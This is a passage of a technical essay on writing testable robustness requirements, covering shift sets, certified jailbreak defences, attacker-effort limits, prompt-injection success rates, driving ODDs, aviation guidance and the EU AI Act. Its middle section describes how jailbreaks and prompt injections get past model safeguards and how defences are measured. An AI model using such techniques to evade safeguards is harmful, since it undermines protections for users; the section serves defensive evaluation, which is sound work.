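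Structured sets are the main reply to the objection that ambiguity sets can include unrealistic shifts. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Half the patients are ill, and doctors test 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. Suppose the testing policy may change, and the ambiguity set contains every subgroup with 20% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Since 27% of the healthy had a test and 27% of the ill did not, the worst subgroup contains only healthy patients with a test and ill patients without one. This subgroup represents a policy of testing every healthy patient and no ill ones, which no hospital would adopt.

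Thams and colleagues instead change the log-odds of a test, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount δ for everyone. If δ lies between −2 and 2, the share of healthy patients tested ranges from 5% to 73%, and the share of ill patients from 27% to 95%. For any given δ, doctors test ill patients more often than healthy ones. An engineer can discuss these limits with a hospital, and can add a second, smaller δ if testing might change more for one group than for the other.

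With many such factors, searching for the worst combination is hard. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss as

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + *g*·δ + ½ δ·*H*δ.

Here *g* is the initial rate at which the loss changes as each factor changes, and *H* describes how that rate changes. Both can be estimated from the original test data. For a single factor, *g* is large if errors are much more common when the factor is present than when it is absent, with everything that influences the factor held equal.

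One test of this used computer-generated faces and a classifier that predicted gender. The set allowed changes to 31 parameters, such as the log-odds that an older woman is bald, and limited the length of the vector of changes to 2. The worst shift found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical case, none of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. With a limit of 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

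Searching by reweighting the test images worked less well. It predicted an accuracy of 82.1% under the shifts it found, but the true accuracy was 88.9%. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few images get very large weights, and the search tends to select the shifts where the estimate is most wrong. The approximation predicted 86.3% for the shifts found with it, which was only about one percentage point too low.

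Structured sets work only for factors that someone has thought of and recorded. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case can be falsely reassuring if the set leaves out an important change, and their method doesn't directly cover a change in the images themselves when the recorded attributes stay the same. Liu and colleagues noticed that the income model did badly on jobs that need communication skills, so they added census data on how well people spoke English. This shrank the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent Y|X-shift was a change in the share of people who speak English well, which a parametric set can include. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota.

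Knowing the structure doesn't guarantee a better model, either. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) examines methods that rely on causal relations staying the same, and finds no way to use them to improve results in new domains on the many tabular datasets it covers. It attributes this to the methods' assumptions, which real tabular data are unlikely to meet.

A requirement may be able to allow for factors that nobody has recorded. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analysed large projects in which social scientists repeated the same experiments in many places. Its 2024 version covers 680 studies at 65 sites. Differences in participants' recorded characteristics did not fully explain the differences in results, so unrecorded factors must have shifted too. But when both shifts were measured on a suitable scale, the unrecorded one was often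 no larger than the recorded one. If AI systems show the same pattern, an engineer could measure how far the recorded inputs differ between two hospitals and allow for a Y|X-shift of up to the same size. However, these were experiments on people, and the pattern would need testing on classifiers before anyone based a requirement on it.

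## Limits on attacker effort for language models

A norm ball makes sense for a photograph because shifting every colour value by 3% leaves the subject unchanged, but text has no natural equivalent. "The patient is now allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one letter, but a doctor could prescribe penicillin only in the second case. "Can I take these two tablets together?" means much the same as "My doctor and my dentist each prescribed something, and I'd like to know whether they mix", though they share almost no words. A set of small changes to a sentence will therefore include some that alter its meaning and leave out most of the rewordings that preserve it.

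Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small, because someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden instructions needs to deceive only the chatbot. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that the text an attacker adds to a request can look odd to any human reader and be longer than the request itself.

### Counting edits

Researchers have still tried to define sets of nearby texts. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *RS-Del* (2023) derives a certificate for edit distance by adapting randomised smoothing to text. The system deletes each word in each copy of the input with a fixed probability, instead of adding noise, and again decides the answer by a vote among the copies' labels.

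Suppose an attacker replaces *r* words and each word is deleted with probability *p*. All the replaced words disappear in a share *p*ʳ of the copies, so the attack can't affect those copies' votes. The label's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. With *p* = 0.9 and a label that started with 99% of the votes, at least 52% remain after six replacements, so the answer can't change. After seven, the guaranteed share is 47%, which is no longer a majority.

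This certificate is hard to obtain because the classifier must give 99% of the fragments the same label, though each contains about a tenth of the words. If each contained half the words, the same calculation would not certify the answer against even one replacement. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the method to tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process, and *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable.

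Such certificates suit tasks like spam detection, where changing six words of a long email rarely changes the right answer. They suit dosage instructions less well, because changing one word can change the right answer. A classifier that keeps its original answer after such a change is wrong, just as it would be if it ignored a 3 changed to an 8 on a speed-limit sign.

### Counting inserted tokens

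Kumar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by certifying against only one kind of mistake, labeling a harmful prompt safe. Their attacker adds up to *d* tokens to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, tries every deletion of up to *d* tokens that could undo the attacker's additions, and runs a filter on each resulting version. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful. One of the versions is always the original request, so if the filter catches a request without an attack, the system also catches it with one.

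With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, the certificate covers 92% of the 520 harmful requests in a standard collection. DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter, caught all 120 harmful requests in its test set. Without the erasing step, an automated attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful request past DistilBERT.

The computation required depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 30-token prompt, guarding against 20 tokens at the end takes 20 extra checks, compared with 410 for a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere and 768,211 for six scattered tokens. With DistilBERT on one data-centre chip, the average time per prompt was 0.3 seconds for the block and 28 seconds for the scattered tokens.

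Each extra check can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake. DistilBERT still accepted more than 98% of safe prompts, but Llama 2's rate fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions is much faster and caught over 90% of attacked prompts in one test, but it removes the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only additions to requests that the filter already recognises. An attacker who rewords a request has written a new prompt, and the 92% figure applies to it only if the filter recognises the new wording as reliably as the old.

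Later work has similar limits. SmoothLLM, another defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds, because attack success rates fell gradually in tests instead of dropping to zero. The paper's own certificate uses a measured probability that an attack fails, so its reliability depends on which attacks were measured.

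*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of tokens that may change in one part of the prompt. On Llama 3, its method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The method scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. These are test results, and the certificate covers only changes within its radius. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certificates to whole conversations.

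### Limiting the attacker

A requirement can instead limit the attacker and leave the text unrestricted. Each *e* in the uncertainty set is then an attacker with a certain skill, access, time, budget and number of attempts. Some limit is necessary because Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that a long enough prompt succeeds.

The number of attempts is the easiest limit to calculate with. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability

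1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* = 0.1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. A requirement that attacks succeed at most 0.1% of the time is therefore compatible with almost any level of risk unless it also specifies the number of attempts. To keep the risk below 5% over 1,000 attempts, *p* has to be below about 1 in 19,500.

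The provider also has to be able to enforce the limit. Suppose *p* is 0.1% and the provider detects 5% of failed attempts, closing the account each time. An attacker with one account then has about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing it. With 50 accounts the chance is 63%, so the price of a new account can matter as much as the detection rate. If the attacker can download the model, the provider can't limit attempts.

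### Attack potential

Computer security has an older method for describing such limits. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, rates attacks by their "attack potential", a score for the effort they take. The rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, lists these point ranges:

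| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

Evaluators add up the points, including some for equipment, and test whether the product resists attacks up to a stated total. An attack that takes several experts more than six months scores at least 27, while one that a layman can carry out in a few days with public information and unlimited access scores 1. The scores are a convention, since nobody can show that needing several experts should add exactly eight points, but a buyer and a supplier can use them to agree on which attacks the product must resist.

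For smartcards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it. This distinction matters even more for language models, because a prompt that experts needed three months to find may take a stranger seconds to copy. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". It also notes that connected devices often get regular patches, while smartcards often can't. A provider can likewise regularly patch a model that runs on its own servers.

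Anthropic uses related factors to rate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, lists four: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much human effort is needed to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The first two measure the possible harm, and the other two are closer to attack potential.

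A limit on the tester's effort is different from a limit on the attacker's. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) describes the European standard EN 17640, which sets evaluators' skill levels and working time in advance. If 20 days of testing find nothing, an attacker with six months might still succeed. The standard therefore includes a method for calculating attack potential, so evaluators can estimate how much effort an attack would take.

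### Success rates by number of attempts

The most detailed public figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Gray Swan, a security firm, tests models with 1,804 attacks from public contests, across 37 scenarios. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The last column gives the chance calculated from the formula for independent attempts.

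| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Among other developers' models, the most robust had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on only five successes in 7,124 test runs, or 0.07%. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%.

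For the other two models, the formula overestimates the risk, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The error grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%. Testers can't reliably calculate the success rate for multiple attempts from the single-attempt rate, so they have to measure it at the number of attempts in the requirement.

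Adaptive attacks also succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1 without detectors for injected text, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. With the detectors on, these figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. On the fixed list, the success rate for coding tasks was 0.3% after 15 attempts.

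The choice of attacker can change which model looks better. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed list but better against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 scenarios. Anthropic describes the adaptive test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually know less about the target and risk detection when they try repeatedly. But it also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. That is one attempt per victim but a thousand in total, so a requirement has to specify whether it counts attempts per target or per attacker.

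Results measured in expert hours are rarer. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with the help of a second, less capable model. A requirement therefore also has to state which other tools the attacker has.

If attacks succeed at a constant average rate, 74 hours of testing without a success gives 95% confidence only that a success takes more than about 25 hours on average. Showing with the same confidence that the average is above 200 hours would take about 600 hours without a success. Both calculations assume that future attackers resemble the testers. Willison (2026) objects that the 6,000 failed attempts in one trial guarantee nothing against an attacker with a more sophisticated approach.

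Public contests draw on a wider range of skills. In one, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026). AI4I (2026) concludes that even the best frontier models can still be broken by sustained automated attacks.

Few developers publish figures that a buyer could compare with a limit on attempts. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, Anthropic gave success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

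### Attackers in official guidance

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, proposes a five-step plan in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan how to reassess the safeguards after release, and justify why all this is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. In the example, testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the estimate to work out how much misuse that effort would deter.

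The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also asks providers to set a "security goal", which specifies the threat actors that their security measures should withstand. These include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects. The code is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

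The security goal is about protecting the model itself, for example from theft. For jailbreaks, the code calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, but it has no comparable list of attackers. The security goal also doesn't have to specify how much time, how much money or how many attempts an attacker has. "Outsiders who don't work for a state" could mean a teenager or a well-funded criminal group, so two companies could adopt the same goal and prepare for very different attacks.

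### Expiry dates and re-tests

A serious objection to all these limits is that automation makes attacks cheaper. Suppose a requirement assumes an attacker with $100, an attempt costs 10 cents, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The attacker can afford 1,000 attempts and has a 1% chance of success. If the price falls to 1 cent, the same $100 buys 10,000 attempts and the chance rises to 9.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Limits in expert hours have the same problem, because once someone turns an expert's technique into a program, other attackers hardly need an expert. A limit on the number of attempts doesn't depend on price, but real attackers may become able to afford more attempts than it assumes.

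One remedy is for the requirement to include a safety margin and an expiry date. If the effort an attack takes halves every six months, a safeguard that must still withstand 20 hours of expert attack after a year has to withstand 80 hours at the start. But nobody knows the actual rate, so the requirement should also list events that trigger a new test.

A model should be re-tested when a new version is released. Fable 5.1 was ten weeks old when Anthropic announced its successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so an annual re-test would have missed it. New attacks are also a reason to re-test, even if the model stays the same. In July 2026, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, it was 4.8%. The benchmark had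 changed, and the published results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, so the earlier figure had partly reflected which attacks the testers used.

A successful bypass should also trigger a test that covers more than the technique that worked. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If 1% of attempts still got through independently of one another, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Attackers can also look for a different technique, so someone other than the supplier should choose the new attacks. If the supplier only repeats the old tests, the results may improve simply because the developers have already fixed those particular weaknesses.

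## Operating conditions in driving, aviation and EU law

Carmakers state limits on the conditions in which a system has to work, such as rain and road surfaces, and call these limits the operational design domain (ODD). They can stay valid for years, unlike limits on attackers, which go out of date as attackers adapt.

The manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD). The international standard ISO 34503 sorts an ODD's attributes into scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). A hypothetical ODD might cover motorways with a central barrier, speeds up to 108 km/h, rain up to 5 millimetres an hour, visibility of at least 150 metres, and no ice. Unless the manufacturer excludes some combinations, this set is a box, so it includes the heaviest permitted rain, the highest permitted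 speed and the worst permitted visibility all at once.

The car also has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), so a limit that its sensors can't check is of little use. Under UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping, the car must then ask the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop safely.

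Leaving the ODD can also change who is responsible. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is largely immune from prosecution for the driving. That immunity ends when the time allowed for a handover runs out. A company therefore has a legal reason to declare a narrow ODD, although its customers will then have to take over more often.

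A list of roads and weather leaves out what other road users may do. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a fuller definition for robots, in which an operational design domain (ODD) includes a bounded set of disturbances and the assumptions of the engineer's model. They then look for the robust safe set, which contains every state from which some way of controlling the robot avoids failure under any disturbance within those bounds. In 50 simulated trials, a four-legged robot faced disturbances from a second program trained to make them as harmful as possible. The robot stayed safe in every trial with their safety filter, in 38% with an older filter and in 16% with none.

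### How far behind to drive

For two cars in one lane, a short formula gives the edge of the robust safe set. It comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Both cars travel at speed *v*. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*, and then it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The rear car can always stop in time if the gap is at least

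*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*).

The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance. This example assumes that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and that the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The gap is then 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

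The table shows what happens when only the bound on the front car changes. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
| 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
| No limit | 139 m | 750 |

If the gap is 83 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). This happens only if the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at no more than 4 m/s², but the guarantee is supposed to cover that case. The value of 8 m/s² isn't a physical limit, since a sports car that stops from 100 km/h in 35 metres brakes at about 11 m/s².

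The guarantee in the last row assumes no limit on the front car's braking. A gap of 139 metres is enough even if that car hits a wall and stops instantly, but the lane then carries about 40% fewer cars than with a bound of 8 m/s². The manufacturer can shorten the gap without changing that bound by improving its own car. Raising the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the gap from 83 metres to 42.

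The bounds also depend on the ODD. On ice, the rear car can't brake at 4 m/s², so 83 metres may not be enough to prevent a collision. If ice limits the rear car to 1.5 m/s² and the front car to 2 m/s², the formula gives 121 metres with the other values unchanged. The argument for 83 metres therefore relies on an ODD that excludes ice.

RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. It aims for a car that never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one. If a driver in front brakes harder than the agreed bound, the car behind may hit it without being at fault under RSS. The bound is therefore partly a social rule, unlike a control engineer's weight *W*, which is a claim about a machine. A regulator could reasonably choose 8 m/s² because harder braking is rare and longer gaps would clog the roads. But passengers also need to know how often drivers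 exceed the bound, which can only be estimated from traffic data. RSS also assumes that the car has detected the other vehicle and measured its speed correctly, so errors by the learned perception system need a separate requirement.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, applies the same idea to safety models in general. It lists the assumptions a model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake or how fast they may drive. It doesn't prescribe the values, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard with bounds of 8 and 10, but a reader can at least see the difference and dispute it.

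### Limits set by human ability

Regulation 157 forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed, the regulation puts numbers on this. The system must avoid a collision if the time to impact, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed. This is the time needed by a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. At 20 metres per second it is 2.02 seconds, or 40 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Closer or more sudden cut-ins lie outside the set.

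The regulation's guidance uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide more generally what is preventable. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which then reaches about 7.6 m/s². The UK's 2024 Act similarly requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

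A standard based on human ability covers situations that nobody thought to list, because an investigator can ask afterwards what a good driver would have done. It also covers situations that are easy for people but may be hard for machines, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But it can excuse a machine for failures it could have avoided. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 13 metres per second, the model driver covers 15 metres before braking and needs at least 26 metres in total to stop. A machine that starts braking after 0.35 seconds needs only about 16. If the machine brakes late and hits the pedestrian, the collision doesn't count as a failure under this standard, because the model driver would have hit the pedestrian too.

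Defenders of the human standard can fairly reply that a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand on a street with parked cars. The reaction times in the guidance don't capture this, so whoever applies the standard has to specify how a careful driver anticipates danger as well as how quickly they react.

### Aviation

Aircraft engineers need to define operating conditions for each learned component as well as for the whole system. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole AI-based system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the component that contains the learned model.

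Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway. Its operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The neural network receives only images, so its operational design domain (ODD) needs limits on the runway's apparent size, the sun's height, image brightness and dirt on the lens. If the mounting tolerance lets the camera point up to 1 degree off its intended direction, the ODD has to include that error too, although pilots would not consider it an operating condition. If the network can receive images outside its ODD during operation, another part of the system has to detect them and respond.

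The ODD also determines which data engineers collect. In EASA's guidance, a situation is an edge case if one parameter has a rare value, and a corner case if at least two do. Suppose low sun, a dirty lens and a wet runway each occur independently in 5% of approaches. Among 10,000 recorded approaches, about 25 will have both low sun and a dirty lens, and only one or two will have all three. Randomly collected data therefore contains very few corner cases, so engineers have to look for them deliberately or simulate them.

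*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the component, and then into requirements for each network inside it. Engineers also have to keep these levels traceable, so that a change in permitted visibility, for example, leads to new image data and new tests.

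EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a head of pilot training lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. This first notice is generic. EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

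The aviation industry is writing its own standard for developing learned components, called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In 2023, Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's chairs, and his colleagues proposed that aviation should define an operational design domain (ODD) through data. Carmakers often start from scenarios, such as a car cutting in, while Kaakai's group starts from the parameters that affect the component and classifies the data it may receive, including data at or beyond the limits. This approach is closer to a control engineer's uncertainty set, although an engineer can still overlook a parameter.

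The committee behind the draft standard began work in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's page at EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a general robustness requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

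Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" but sets no threshold. It doesn't settle what to do when making a system more resilient reduces its accuracy, as happens with the image classifiers that are easiest to verify. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness against which the provider has tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

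Article 15 puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers usually treat them as a robustness problem. The difference matters when a company divides up the work. A team responsible for "robustness" might test the applicant-ranking software on misspelt and badly scanned applications, and assume that the security team is testing for hidden text instructing the software to favour a candidate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the legal terms to the research.

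The Act limits the conditions, but not with numbers. The provider declares an intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. The draft standard in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose, which also covers sales material. An advertisement that promises good rankings for "any CV" could therefore enlarge the set of conditions the provider has to cover, even if the manual mentions only typed applications in German.

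Article 9 also requires a provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it can't exclude every difficult case by declaring a narrow purpose. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might feed handwritten applications into software intended for typed ones. Employers have to follow the instructions, but the provider still has to assess the risk that some won't.

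"Reasonably foreseeable" is a much better limit than the "any circumstances" in ISO/IEC's definition of robustness, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement. After an accident, almost any cause can look foreseeable. Regulation 157 and IEEE 2846 use the same words, but there they have to be translated into a braking rate or a time to impact. Article 9 comes closest to this when it requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but it lets the provider choose the metrics, the thresholds and the test conditions.

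The same draft, which covers logging, explains that a provider or an authority should be able to verify from a system's logs that it was working "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". This is possible only if someone has described those boundaries as conditions that the system can record. The system can log the language and file type of a job application, but not whether the provider intended it to be used for that kind of job.

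Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery into the same group. The regulation also requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components in aviation.

### Dates and the missing standard

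The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The European Union cites the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

A system placed on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. A recruitment product released in early 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

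Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and reviews each one after publication. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that systems following it meet the corresponding legal requirements.

Robustness was originally part of the draft prEN 18229-2, titled "Part 2: Accuracy and robustness" in *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute. The standards bodies have since split that part. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and StandICT.eu lists accuracy as Part 4. DIN records Part 5, "Robustness", as a project that began on 4 August 2026, and lists no draft. DIN's entry for the Part 2 draft still has the old title, but its summary is about transparency.

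Other parts are further ahead. Part 1, on logging, went out for public comment in May 2026, and the consultation on Part 3, on human oversight, ran until 7 October, according to DIN. The first standard to support the Act concerns quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, about three months after adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

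These dates allow a rough estimate of when a robustness standard could appear. Part 1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, a year after its public consultation began. If a robustness draft went out for comment in December 2026 and took as long, it would be published in December 2027, just as the rules for recruitment software begin to apply. The Commission's listing would take another three months, until March 2028. The process could be faster. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies decided in October 2025 to let a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on a draft if its public consultation went well. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

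In the meantime, providers may look to guidance such as the *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding document from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. It cites prEN 18229-2 as a technical reference for robustness, but the draft that now has that number is about transparency.

Part 5 may not specify the uncertainty set even once it is published. The summaries of the logging, transparency and accuracy parts all describe them as "not specific to any particular sector", and Tamponi and colleagues criticise the planned standards for this. If Part 5 takes the same approach, a maker of recruitment software will still have to decide how many misspelt words and how poor a scan its product must tolerate.

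## One requirement written out in full and tested

The requirement "The pedestrian detector shall perform under any circumstances" needs numbers before it can be tested. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a full set of these numbers for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator.

SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds from impact, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The car brakes at full force if the first network recognises a pedestrian and the second doesn't reject the image.

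SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with a clean camera and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves at less than 15 km/h. Within these limits, the detector has to meet several targets, including these four:

- It recognises at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
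- It misses at most 7% within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

The detector must also perform "in all situations Ego may encounter within the defined ODD", where Ego is the car. This requirement is close to the sentence about any circumstances, but limiting it to the defined ODD makes it testable.

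Even a precise target can be tested against the wrong limit. The last target allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared their results with a limit of 3%. In the final tests with the anomaly detector on, the figure was 2.3%, so SMIRK passed the test but failed the requirement as written.

### How much frost should a detector tolerate?

SMIRK's ODD excludes frost, dirt and low sun, which real cars encounter. An engineer who wants to include frost has to say how much. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a vision system should cope with as much degradation as people can.

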